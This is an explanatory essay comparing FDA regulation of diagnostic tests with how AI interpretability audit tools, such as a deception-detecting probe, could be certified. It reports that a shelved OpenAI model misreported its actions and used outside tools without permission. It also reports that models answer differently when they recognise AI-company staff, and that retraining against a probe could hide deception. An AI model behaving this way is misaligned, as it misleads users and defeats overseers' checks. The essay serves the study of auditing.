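# How diagnostic tests are regulated, and what this offers for certifying AI audit tools

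## Diagnostic tests, interpretability audits and the question of acceptance

A diagnostic test checks whether a person has a particular condition, often using a sample of blood or tissue. Doctors treat patients based on the results, so regulators in the United States have had to decide what evidence a test needs before anyone acts on its result. People who oversee AI now face a similar decision about interpretability audits. An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings to find out whether the model has a stated property, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive. Researchers already do these audits but have not agreed on how good an audit must be to justify releasing a model or holding it back.

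Outside auditors are about to start work at the largest American AI companies, which makes this a practical matter. On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The six companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026," according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By that date, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a process for implementing technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary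 and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These deadlines add dates to the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September, which President Trump and the heads of the companies signed. (Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the December list has SpaceX instead.) Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then independently assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and a board committee receives everyone's reports. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that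 the White House announced no means of enforcement. The requirements for outside assessment are also broad.

The commitments, as quoted in the press, do not specify which audit tools count as reliable, which methods to use or how accurate a method must be. Yet an auditor needs some standard for effective detection to judge whether a company's detection is "operating as intended". The December statement also refers to monitoring alignment around "critical areas", which still lack a full definition according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the American news site Semafor. Auditors cannot rely on professional custom either, because no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko found in September in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

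### What an auditor can look at inside a model

A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes through many layers of computation. An audit tool is the method or software an auditor uses to interpret those numbers. Three kinds come up most often.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. They collect activations from examples with and without the property, and the classifier learns to separate the two groups. Probes are fast and take little compute, but a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property the researchers intended.

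A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers guess a label for each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, and an auditor can then search for features that seem to concern a topic such as concealment. The labels are interpretations, and the rewriting loses some of the information in the original activations.

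Circuit analysis traces how parts of a model work together to produce a particular output. Researchers switch a component off, or replace its activations with those from another input, and observe how the output changes. This gives causal evidence, which the other two tools do not give by themselves, but it usually covers only one narrow behaviour at a time and takes a lot of work.

Researchers test these tools on models that they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a secret goal. Such a model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. A tool that misses the planted flaw deserves little trust elsewhere, but even a tool that finds it could miss flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training, since those may look different inside the model and be harder to detect.

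An audit could inform several decisions about a model. The developer might release it, release it only to selected customers, or keep it for internal use under close monitoring. After a bad result, the developer might train the model further or, if it has already been released, withdraw it.

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before a planned October release. In an interview for the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor and was not reliable enough to release safely. According to Jain, it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside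 tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Test results have already kept a frontier model off the market, though these were not necessarily interpretability tests. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes two evaluations, one of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions. An evaluator can judge both by comparing what a model did with what it was allowed to do and what it told the user. OpenAI had assessed the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, partly through simulated tasks. An interpretability audit would provide a different kind of evidence, and the people deciding whether to release a model would need to know how often that evidence is wrong.

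### The example probe

Suppose an audit firm has trained a probe, referred to here as the example probe, to detect deception in a language model. An answer is deceptive if the model tries to make the user believe something that conflicts with the information the model has.

While the model writes an answer, the probe reads the activations from one layer in the middle of the network. At each token (a word or a piece of a word) those activations form a vector *h* with several thousand entries. During training the probe has learned a weight for every entry, which together make up a vector *w*, and a constant *b*. It computes

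*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the activations come to resemble those of the deceptive training examples. The average of *s* over all the tokens in an answer is that answer's score. If the score exceeds a threshold that the firm fixed in advance, the probe flags the answer.

The firm's staff run the probe before release, on a few thousand test conversations, and send the results to the developer's safety team and to the board committee. They work on the developer's own computers, because the probe needs the model's activations and few developers would give the firm a copy of the model. They will also need to talk to the developer's engineers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents and nobody to talk to get nothing done.

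### Counting errors

To measure how often a test is wrong, evaluators compare its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether the condition is present. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. The invented figures below show how the example probe might perform on 1,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive according to the reference standard.

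| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe flags the answer** | 90 | 45 |
| **Probe clears the answer** | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity here is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and specificity is 855 out of 900, or 95%. Lowering the threshold would raise sensitivity by catching some of the ten missed deceptions, but it would reduce specificity by flagging more honest answers.

The chance that a flagged answer is deceptive depends on how common deception is, as well as on these two figures. In the table, 90 of the 135 flags are correct, or two in three. If only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, the same probe would flag about 5,085 answers out of 100,000, only 90 of them correctly. The probe also scores single answers, while the board has to decide about a whole model, so someone must state how many flags, and of what kind, should count against release.

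The whole table depends on its column headings, which are often easier to fill in for medicine. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, so a panel of ophthalmologists can supply the reference standard. A 2016 evaluation found high sensitivity and specificity against that standard.

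Deception has no equivalent panel. An argument in the same paper explains why, although its subject is the claims that AI systems make about people. Let *O* be everything that evaluators can observe and *Z* a hidden attribute. Any account of how the two are related has the form *p*(*o*)·*q*(*z* | *o*), where *p*(*o*) is the distribution of the observations and *q* is the proposed link from observations to attribute. Summing over *z* gives *p*(*o*), whatever *q* is. Accounts that disagree completely about the hidden attribute can therefore fit the observations equally well, and more observations of the same kind will not separate them. For example, more transcripts will not help evaluators distinguish an honest language model from a deceptive one that never slips during testing, because both produce the same transcripts.

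Mukundan and colleagues see new kinds of evidence and justified assumptions as two ways to solve the problem. Interpretability provides new evidence, because activations add to what evaluators can observe. It also needs justified assumptions, because the link from activations to deception is itself a *q* that needs support. Model organisms provide some of that support, assuming that planted deception resembles deception that arises naturally. That assumption is the weakest point in the case for the example probe, and high sensitivity on model organisms does not strengthen it.

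### Three kinds of validity

People who evaluate medical tests distinguish three properties that are often all described as "accuracy". Analytical validity is how accurately and repeatably a test measures what it is meant to measure. Clinical validity is how well the result tracks the condition of interest in the people doctors will test. Clinical utility is whether acting on the result improves outcomes.

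A test can have analytical validity but lack clinical validity. Laboratories can read a common variant of the MTHFR gene with near-perfect accuracy, and doctors used to order the test for patients with blood clots. But the variant turned out to be a very poor predictor of clots, and in 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised against ordering the test for that purpose.

An AI counterpart would be a test that asks a model a fixed set of questions and introduces the questioner as an employee of the model's developer. The test might give the same result on every run and record the answers without error, yet it could still mislead about how the model treats the public. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks and varied only the identity they presented. According to Krywko's account, the models tended to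 answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with AI company employees. The effects were small on average, so they are a reason to check such a test but not to discard it. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the problem harder to spot.

Probes can fail in the same way. If most of the deceptive answers in the example probe's training set came from role-play, the firm's probe may be detecting role-play instead of deception.

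Clinical utility is a separate question because it concerns what people do with a result. Mukundan and colleagues observe that a system may predict outcomes well without any evidence that using its scores to make decisions improves those outcomes. A scan that correctly finds slow-growing tumours does not help patients if the tumours would never have troubled them and the surgery does harm. Similarly, a developer who keeps retraining a model until the example probe stops flagging it may end up with an honest model, or with one whose deception the probe can no longer detect.

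### Who checks what in the United States

Two federal agencies do most of the oversight of medical tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews tests as medical devices. It looks at the maker's evidence that a test performs well enough for its stated use, which in practice means evidence of analytical and clinical validity. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which set rules for staff, quality control and record-keeping. CLIA also covers whether a laboratory can get accurate results from a test, but not whether those results have any bearing on disease.

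The division exists because either a worthless test or a careless laboratory can produce bad results. But the agencies have awkwardly overlapping responsibilities for tests that a single laboratory designs and uses itself, and they largely leave assessing clinical utility to insurers and the medical bodies that write treatment guidelines.

An interpretability audit could go wrong in the same two ways, through a flaw in the probe or a mistake by the people who run it. The accord does not assign a government agency to check for either. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's board. Duball describes the arrangement as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. An audit firm that compiled a full evidence file for the example probe would have no regulator to send it to.

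## Intended use, risk class and FDA's routes to market

A company that makes a medical test, unlike the firm behind the example probe, has a regulator to send its file to. The first thing FDA needs from the company is a statement of intended use: what the test is for, on whom, by whom and for which decision. FDA judges the rest of the file against that statement, so the evidence only has to show that the test is good enough for the stated purpose. (Regulators ask for a similar statement, the context of use, when they accept a measurement tool.)

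The intended use statement for PD-L1 IHC 22C3 pharmDx, a lung tumour test, shows how detailed these statements can be. According to FDA's summary, the test uses a named antibody and a named staining machine to detect the protein PD-L1 in non-small cell lung cancer tissue preserved in formalin and paraffin. A tumour counts as expressing PD-L1 if at least 1% of its living cells take up the stain, and as expressing it highly if at least 50% do. The result helps doctors identify patients for treatment with the drug Keytruda. A company that wanted to sell the same antibody to test stomach tumours would be making a new claim and would need evidence for it.

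### From intended use to risk class

FDA sorts devices, including tests, into three classes. All devices must meet the general controls, which cover labelling, good manufacturing practice, registration, record-keeping and problem reporting. Class I devices need to meet only these. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which FDA writes for each type of device and which often specify performance evidence. A class III device needs full approval, based on evidence about that particular device.

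A test's risk class depends partly on the harm a wrong result could do. Tests seldom injure anyone directly, and most of the harm comes from how doctors act on the result. In its order on tests for cancer patients, *Hematology and Pathology Devices; Reclassification of In Situ Hybridization Test Systems* (2026), FDA gives the example of a false result that delays access to a more suitable treatment.

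A device belongs in class III, the highest class, if it supports or sustains life, as Mondaq's *FDA proposes rule to reclassify oncology therapeutic nucleic acid based test systems* explains, or if there is too little information to tell whether lesser controls would keep it safe and effective. Any type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III automatically, however harmless. It stays there until FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a device outside that class.

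One technology can fall into all three classes, depending on its use. Immunohistochemistry is the technique behind the PD-L1 test. A pathologist stains a slice of tissue with an antibody that sticks to one protein, then looks for the colour under a microscope. FDA's *Medical Devices; Classification/Reclassification of Immunohistochemistry Reagents and Kits* (1998) put a stain in class I if it only supports a diagnosis that the pathologist makes by conventional means. Makers of such stains need not file anything before selling them. FDA reasoned that failures would be easy to spot, because laboratories run positive and negative control samples with every stain and most slides contain some normal tissue for comparison.

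A stain went into class II if its result reached the treating doctor as independent information that ordinary slides could not confirm, and the claim about what the result meant was widely accepted and well supported by evidence. Every other use, such as staining for a new marker that conventional examination could not confirm, went into class III.

FDA first proposed class III for stains that detect oestrogen and progesterone receptors in breast cancer, but settled on class II after several commenters objected. By then the medical literature supported doctors' reliance on these results, and makers could check their stains against chemical tests that FDA had already approved. Few AI audit tools could meet either condition today. Most would fall outside the scheme, because FDA required neither a filing nor compliance with the general controls for stains sold only for research.

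### Three routes to market

Most class II tests reach the market through a 510(k), named after the section of the law that requires it. The maker picks a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market that does not need full approval. It sends FDA a description of the new test, the proposed labelling, a comparison with the predicate and usually some performance data. FDA clears the test if it finds the two "substantially equivalent", meaning that they have the same intended use and that any differences in technology do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Other makers can then use the cleared test as a predicate.

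A new intended use normally rules out equivalence, but some changes to a test can fall within the existing intended use. In its 2026 order, FDA said an existing cancer test could still be the predicate for one with a new cut-off, or for one used with a new drug, if the maker's data showed the change stayed within the predicate's intended use.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for class III devices. The maker submits a complete scientific case, normally including clinical studies, and describes how it makes the device. FDA must find reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The approval covers that device alone, so a competitor cannot cite it as a predicate and has to build its own case. Six years after an approval, FDA may use the maker's safety and effectiveness data, but not its trade secrets, to decide whether that type of device still belongs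 in class III.

The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate but do not seem risky enough for class III. Congress created it in 1997, and since 2012 makers have been able to apply directly, without first failing to get 510(k) clearance. The maker submits evidence of the device's benefits and risks and proposes controls for the risks. FDA must find that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Otherwise, the device stays in class III.

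A successful De Novo request also creates a new device type that later makers' tests can join. In May 2022, FDA granted one to Fujirebio for a test of amyloid proteins in spinal fluid, which helps doctors assess whether a patient has the brain plaques of Alzheimer's disease. FDA also set special controls for any later test of the same type. In 2025, Fujirebio obtained a 510(k) clearance for a blood test, using the spinal fluid test as its predicate. FDA (2026) has since added the class and its special controls to its regulations through a final order published in April. Any company that wants to sell such a test must now meet those controls.

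The standard filing fees in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* for fiscal 2027 are $28,653 for a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for a PMA. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of each.

### How a chain of equivalence drifts

A predicate may itself have reached the market by matching an earlier device, which matched one earlier still. The chain can end at a product sold before 1976 that nobody ever tested thoroughly. Small losses can also add up along the chain. If each new test misses 3% of the positive cases its predicate caught and catches no others, the tenth successor will catch 0.97^10, or about 74%, of the cases the first test caught, even though every comparison looked good.

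Something similar has happened with implants. In 2010, DePuy recalled its ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip, because too many were failing early. FDA had cleared the hip without asking for a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, in a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices over about five decades.

The best-known criticism of 510(k) is *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, a 2011 report that FDA requested from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. The institute's committee concluded that 510(k) could not check safety and effectiveness while the standard was equivalence to an earlier device, because nobody had systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices to which later clearances trace back. It advised FDA to design a replacement for 510(k) instead of trying to repair it, and to cover devices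 both before and after sale. The committee added that it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe.

Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device centre, replied that the agency did not think 510(k) should be eliminated but was open to improving it. Stephen Ubl, president of the device makers' trade association AdvaMed, said the conclusions did not deserve serious consideration because the committee wanted to replace the existing programme with an untested, unspecified one. Congress kept 510(k). In 2018 FDA reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it began encouraging makers to choose newer ones.

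Neither reply fully answered the committee. A good record for past devices is some reassurance, but we still learn little about a new device from its equivalence to an untested one. Special controls are a better answer because every maker has to meet them, whichever predicate it picks. But they help only if FDA has required the right evidence, and many older device types have no special controls.

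### Cancer tests leave the highest class

The quality of those lists matters more now that FDA is moving many of the highest-risk tests to the 510(k) route. Shuren announced the plan in January 2024 and said it would mostly affect companion diagnostics and tests for infectious diseases (Al-Faruque, 2024, *FDA proposes down-classifying most high-risk IVDs*). A companion diagnostic is a test that doctors need in order to use a particular drug safely or effectively, often because it identifies the patients likely to benefit.

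FDA's latest proposal, published in November 2026, would move immunohistochemistry tests for use with an approved cancer drug from class III to class II. *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* (Gayed, 2026), an article in a newsletter for investors, gives the details. The filing fee for a new test would fall from $636,732 to $28,653, figures that match FDA's fee table. FDA's target time for a decision would fall from 180 days to 90, or from 285 to 112 counting days when the file is back with the company. Tests that already have approval would move to class II automatically.

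FDA approved the first of these tests, HercepTest, in September 1998. Gayed attributes its place in class III to the automatic rule for new devices and writes that nobody at FDA had assessed its risk first. That seems a little unfair, because FDA's immunohistochemistry rule had taken effect the month before and reserved class III for stains whose claims were not yet widely accepted. The first test tied to a cancer drug would probably have been put in class III anyway.

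Since then, by Gayed's count from the notice, FDA has approved 22 original applications for such tests and about 270 supplements, which are filings for later changes. Its database holds 48 adverse-event reports on these tests, more than 70% of which mention no known harm to the patient. There have been 11 recalls, none in the most serious category. Two rival makers, Ventana and Dako, account for 12 of the 14 older approvals that FDA relied on, and Ventana had petitioned in January 2026 to move PD-L1 tests to a lower risk class. Gayed suspects that the supplements had become a burden even for the companies that the high barrier to entry protected.

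FDA gave similar reasons for its November 2025 proposal on genetic tests that match patients to cancer drugs. According to Dark Daily (2025), the agency cited extensive data from past approvals, well-understood technology and a lack of significant safety signals once the tests were on the market. In August 2026 it finalised the same change for in situ hybridisation tests, which look for particular DNA sequences in tumour tissue. It expects more manufacturers to enter the market and more patients to have access to the tests.

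The proposals have met little opposition so far. Comments on the November 2026 proposal are open until 11 January 2027. Fewer than five commenters, mostly from the device industry, responded to the in situ hybridisation proposal, and all of them supported it. The College of American Pathologists also supported the genetic test proposal, but asked for enough detail in the labelling (CAP Today, *CAP supports device reclassification proposal, suggests ways to strengthen Medicare Advantage*, 2026).

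The safety record deserves more doubt than it has received, because the 48 reports cannot show how often these tests are wrong. A patient with a false negative result may never get the drug, and nobody has a reason to file a report. FDA faced this problem in 1998, when it knew of no immunohistochemistry failures in its reporting database but acknowledged that the medical literature described some. The approval files are better evidence because they contain studies designed to find errors.

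FDA requires less evidence as it gains experience with a type of test, but the reduction is smaller than you might expect from the fees. Under the August order, it still requires clinical data from specimens representative of the intended patients, proof that results are repeatable near the cut-off, and a written rationale for the cut-off. It dropped a proposed requirement for data on how long reagents stay stable, partly because of what it had learned from problem reports and recalls. The saving comes mostly from the lighter review and from knowing in advance what FDA will require.

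### Two intended uses for the example probe

The example probe's evidence file should open with a statement of intended use. The firm might want to sell the probe as a way of choosing transcripts for people to read:

> *Statement A.* The probe scores English-language answers from one named version of one language model, using activations from one specified layer, during testing before release. Trained reviewers read the full transcript of every answer that scores above the threshold and decide whether the answer is deceptive. The probe is used to help choose transcripts for review. A low score is not evidence that an answer or a model is honest.

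Or it might want the probe's result to count directly towards release:

> *Statement B.* The probe scores 2,000 answers that one named version of a language model gives to a fixed set of test conversations, using activations from one specified layer. A model with at most 120 flagged answers meets the deception criterion for public release. The developer's board committee may rely on this result as a reason to release the model.

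The software, the weights and the threshold are the same under both statements. Under statement A, a false flag wastes some of a reviewer's time. A missed deception is worse, but the developer has agreed not to treat a low score as reassurance, so its other checks should continue as before. Under statement B, a mistake could lead to the public release of a deceptive model, and no later step in the procedure would catch it.

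Statement B also claims far more. Suppose the probe has the invented accuracy from earlier, 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors on different answers are independent. It would then flag about 100 of 2,000 answers from a completely honest model, all wrongly, and the model would pass about 98% of the time. A model that deceives in one answer out of 100 would get about 117 flags, 18 of them correct, and would still pass about 64% of the time. A model that deceives in one answer out of 1,000 would pass 97% of the time, almost as often as the honest one. The probe is therefore nearly useless as a release test for rare deception, even if it is quite useful for finding transcripts to read.

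The reasoning in FDA's 1998 rule separates the two statements in the same way. Statement B describes a class III use because the result goes straight to the decision-maker, can't readily be confirmed by other means, and rests on a claim that isn't widely accepted. FDA has also suggested sorting medical devices built on generative AI by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter. Statement B ranks higher on both measures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the general idea in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

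Statement A fits class I poorly, even though a person checks every flag. The stains in class I support a diagnosis that a pathologist makes from the tissue. The probe, by contrast, determines which transcripts anyone reads, so reviewers would see its false alarms but never the transcripts it missed. Reading a transcript is also a weaker check than a pathologist's examination of tissue, because a deceptive answer can look honest.

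Class II fits the probe better. FDA's *Product Classification* already lists software that measures stained tissue under a human operator's control as Class II, requiring a 510(k). One sensible special control would require reviewers to also read a random sample of the transcripts the probe clears, so that they have a chance of noticing what it misses.

### A route for the first audit tool

If an official body applied FDA's system to audit tools, the first tool submitted would have no predicate, so it could not use the 510(k) route. It would start in class III by default, and its developer could choose between a De Novo request and full approval.

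For statement A, De Novo is the better choice. The risks are moderate, and a reviewing body could already write useful controls. It could require results on model organisms that the firm did not train itself, a rationale for the threshold, and fresh performance data for every new model on which a customer wants to use the probe. The fresh performance data matter most for preventing drift. Without them, a second firm could show that its probe agrees with the first firm's, and a third firm that its probe agrees with the second's. If the first probe had actually learned to detect role-play, all three would detect role-play, and the comparisons would not reveal it.

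Letting the first applicant shape the list is risky. An audit firm will naturally propose tests that its own probe passes, and later firms will have to follow the same list. The reviewing body would need enough expertise of its own to add tests that the applicant left out.

Statement B should go through full approval, and on present evidence it should fail. FDA can move a device into class II only when it knows enough to write special controls that would give reasonable assurance. Nobody knows yet which controls would do that for a claim that a model is honest enough to release, because evaluators still lack a good reference standard for deception that arises in ordinary training. Makers of receptor stains, by contrast, had an approved chemical test to compare their results with.

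The obvious objection is that review would be too slow. If it took anything like the 285 days that FDA and applicants aim for, the developer might well have replaced the model before the decision arrived. A De Novo decision would have the same problem, though less severely if the body approved a procedure for revalidating the probe on new models instead of starting a new review for each one. A faster process would not help statement B, which would still be refused because the evidence is missing.

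Experience under statement A could eventually supply some of it. Each flag that a reviewer confirms or rejects, and each deception found in the random sample of cleared transcripts, adds to the record of how the probe performs on ordinary models. FDA took 28 years and 22 approvals to propose moving immunohistochemistry tests for cancer drugs to a lower risk class. Audit tools might move down sooner, since a firm can run thousands of test conversations in a day, but only if developers let someone collect the results across companies.

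FDA controls what a maker claims in a test's statement of intended use, but doctors remain largely free to use the test for something else, a problem medicine has never fully solved. Similarly, a board committee could buy the probe under statement A, see few flags and treat that as a reason to release the model. To prevent this, the rules would have to bind the developer as well as the audit firm.

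## Analytical validation: does the tool give the same answer twice?

For either intended use, the audit firm first has to show that its probe measures something consistently. Makers of medical tests do this with a standard set of studies. Most follow protocols from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a nonprofit that writes laboratory standards. A protocol covers how to run a study and analyse the results, but the maker usually decides in advance how much error is acceptable.

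Fujirebio's blood test for Alzheimer's plaques, which FDA cleared in May 2025, is a useful example. The test, called Lumipulse, measures two proteins in blood plasma, pTau217 and amyloid 1-42, and the laboratory divides the first by the second. A ratio of 0.00370 or less is negative, 0.00738 or more is positive, and anything in between is indeterminate. About 15 of the 44 pages in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* cover analytical performance. (Laboratories that run a test also have a duty under CLIA to verify or establish its performance themselves.)

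### Accuracy without a certified standard

Accuracy is how close a test's average result comes to the true value, and laboratories call the difference bias. In one CLSI protocol, the laboratory takes at least 25 measurements of materials with known concentrations, over five or more days, and compares the results with those concentrations. The test passes if the bias stays within the chosen limit.

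Someone has to assign those values reliably. No certified reference material exists for pTau217, so Fujirebio prepared its own calibrators and traced them to an in-house master standard. It traced the amyloid calibrators to its earlier spinal fluid test. Lumipulse readings can therefore be consistent with one another, but another maker's test might give a different reading for the same blood sample.

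The example probe is in the same position, because nobody can supply an answer that contains a certified amount of deception. A score of 0.4 therefore has meaning only on the audit firm's own scale. The firm can still keep a fixed set of transcripts as its master standard and check every new version of the probe against it.

It should also keep the labelling procedure fixed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had AI graders score the same model-written answers under different settings. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

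### Precision

Precision is how closely repeated results agree. CLSI's *User Verification of Precision Implementation Guide* defines repeatability as the agreement when everything stays essentially the same, and reproducibility as the agreement when runs, days, operators and reagent lots all vary.

The standard single-site study, EP05, lasts 20 days. As CLSI (2014) describes it, the laboratory does two runs a day and measures each sample twice per run, which gives 80 results per sample. Statisticians then divide the variation by source:

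SD²(within laboratory) = SD²(within run) + SD²(between runs) + SD²(between days)

Fujirebio tested five plasma samples repeatedly in this way. One had an average ratio of 0.00372, just above the lower cut-off. Its overall standard deviation was 0.00038, about 10% of the average (0.00036 within runs, 0.00011 between runs and zero between days). The same sample tested negative 38 times and indeterminate 42 times.

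This split is expected, because any test with random error will give mixed results on a sample that sits at a cut-off. None of the 80 results was positive, which matters more. Because the indeterminate zone is wide, ordinary measurement error rarely, if ever, turns a clear negative into a positive.

Fujirebio then tested three reagent lots at one site, and one lot at three sites, measuring each sample 90 times in each study. The borderline sample was negative 59 times in the lot study and 46 times in the site study. (FDA's summary seems to have swapped the results tables for these two studies, but the average ratios show which is which.) For one strongly positive sample, differences between lots produced variation equal to 9.4% of the average, compared with 2.3% within runs. The package insert therefore warns that a change of lot could move a borderline patient from negative to indeterminate.

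Simple repeatability is almost worthless as evidence about a probe, because the probe does fixed arithmetic and will give a stored transcript the same score every time, apart from rounding. Scores vary when the transcript or the probe changes. A model's output is partly random, so the same question may produce a different answer on another run, and a user may phrase the question differently. Another analyst may also train the probe with a different random seed, layer or set of examples. A retrained probe is the nearest equivalent of a new reagent lot, and a second firm that trains its own probe resembles a second site.

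Small differences between versions could change a release decision. At the example probe's specificity of 95%, a completely honest model would pass under statement B 98% of the time. If retraining lowered the specificity to 94%, the same model would pass only about half the time, and at 93% it would pass about 4% of the time.

Researchers have found that the random seed matters little when a probe is tested on familiar material, but results on unfamiliar material are mixed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that probes for dishonesty in one small model had an AUC of 1 with all three seeds on familiar questions, and between 0.9944 and 0.9987 on a different set. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *The Confidence Manifold*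 (2026) reports that, for probes that predict whether an answer is correct, the standard deviation of AUC across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models, but rose to about 0.20 for two models when the probes were tested on a dataset they weren't trained on.

The choice of layer can also matter more on unfamiliar material. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares deception a model was told to commit with deception it committed without being told to. Probes trained and tested on instructed deception were perfect at all five layers. Probes trained on the instructed prompts and then applied to spontaneously deceptive answers were 50% accurate at layers 20 and 25, no better than guessing, but 87% accurate at layer 35.

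Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, came closest to a full precision study. They trained 2,000 probes on one model and divided the variation in AUC by source, much as EP05 does. They trained each probe on a pair of instructions, such as pretending to be an honest person and pretending to be a deceptive one. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. Results on a larger model were similar. The layer would probably explain more of the variation in a harder comparison, since the lies here were fairly explicit.

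The instruction pair has such a large effect because it helps define what the probe detects. On a set of questions where models face pressure to lie about facts they know, the standard pair gave an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a pair written about lying under pressure gave 0.697. Two audit firms using different pairs would measure partly different things, so the intended use statement should specify the pair.

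The example probe's precision study should therefore vary the model's answers, the wording of the questions and the probe's training, and report the variation from each source separately. The firm should not write all the paraphrases of the questions itself. CLSI's *Evaluation of Precision of Quantitative Measurement Procedures* (2025) assumes that sources of variation are independent, and twenty paraphrases by one analyst will probably resemble each other more than questions from twenty users would.

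### Limit of blank and limit of detection

Even a sample with no target in it usually gives some signal. The limit of blank (LoB) is the highest reading to expect from such a sample, and the limit of detection (LoD) is the smallest amount that the test can reliably tell apart from a blank. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give the formulas from CLSI's EP17 protocol:

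LoB = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

LoD = LoB + 1.645 × SD of weak positives

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. So 5% of blanks will exceed the LoB, and 5% of samples at the LoD will fall below the LoB.

A maker normally takes about 60 measurements of each kind, using at least two instruments and two reagent lots. It then tests samples at the proposed LoD. If more than 5% of the results fall below the LoB, the proposed LoD is too low and the maker has to estimate it again with a stronger sample. Armbruster and Pry reject an older method that used only blanks, because it gives no evidence that a weak positive could be distinguished from a blank.

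To find the LoB for pTau217, Fujirebio measured plasma samples from which it had removed the protein. Its three reagent lots gave LoBs of 0.018, 0.020 and 0.025 picograms per millilitre, and it claimed the highest. It also claimed the highest LoD from the three lots, 0.041 picograms per millilitre.

Suppose that answers from clean models, meaning models with no known deception, have an average score of 0.10 on the example probe, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Weakly deceptive answers, perhaps from model organisms, have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then

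LoB = 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.04 = 0.166

LoD = 0.166 + 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.248

A score above 0.166 would be unusual for a clean model. Deceptive answers would exceed that score 95% of the time if they averaged 0.248, but only about 75% of the time if they averaged 0.20.

These figures depend on the scores being normally distributed, and probe scores may well not be. Suppose 90% of the clean answers score about 0.087, and the other 10% are fiction and score 0.22. The mean is still 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.04, so the formula gives the same LoB, but 10% of clean answers now exceed it instead of 5%. Ranking the blank scores and using the 95th percentile as the LoB avoids this problem. Fujirebio used a method of this kind, which does not assume a normal distribution, for its LoB.

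The blanks are harder to obtain for a probe. A laboratory can remove a protein from plasma, but nobody can certify that a model is free of deception. If a supposedly clean model sometimes deceives, its high scores will raise the limit of blank (LoB), and the probe will miss more deception.

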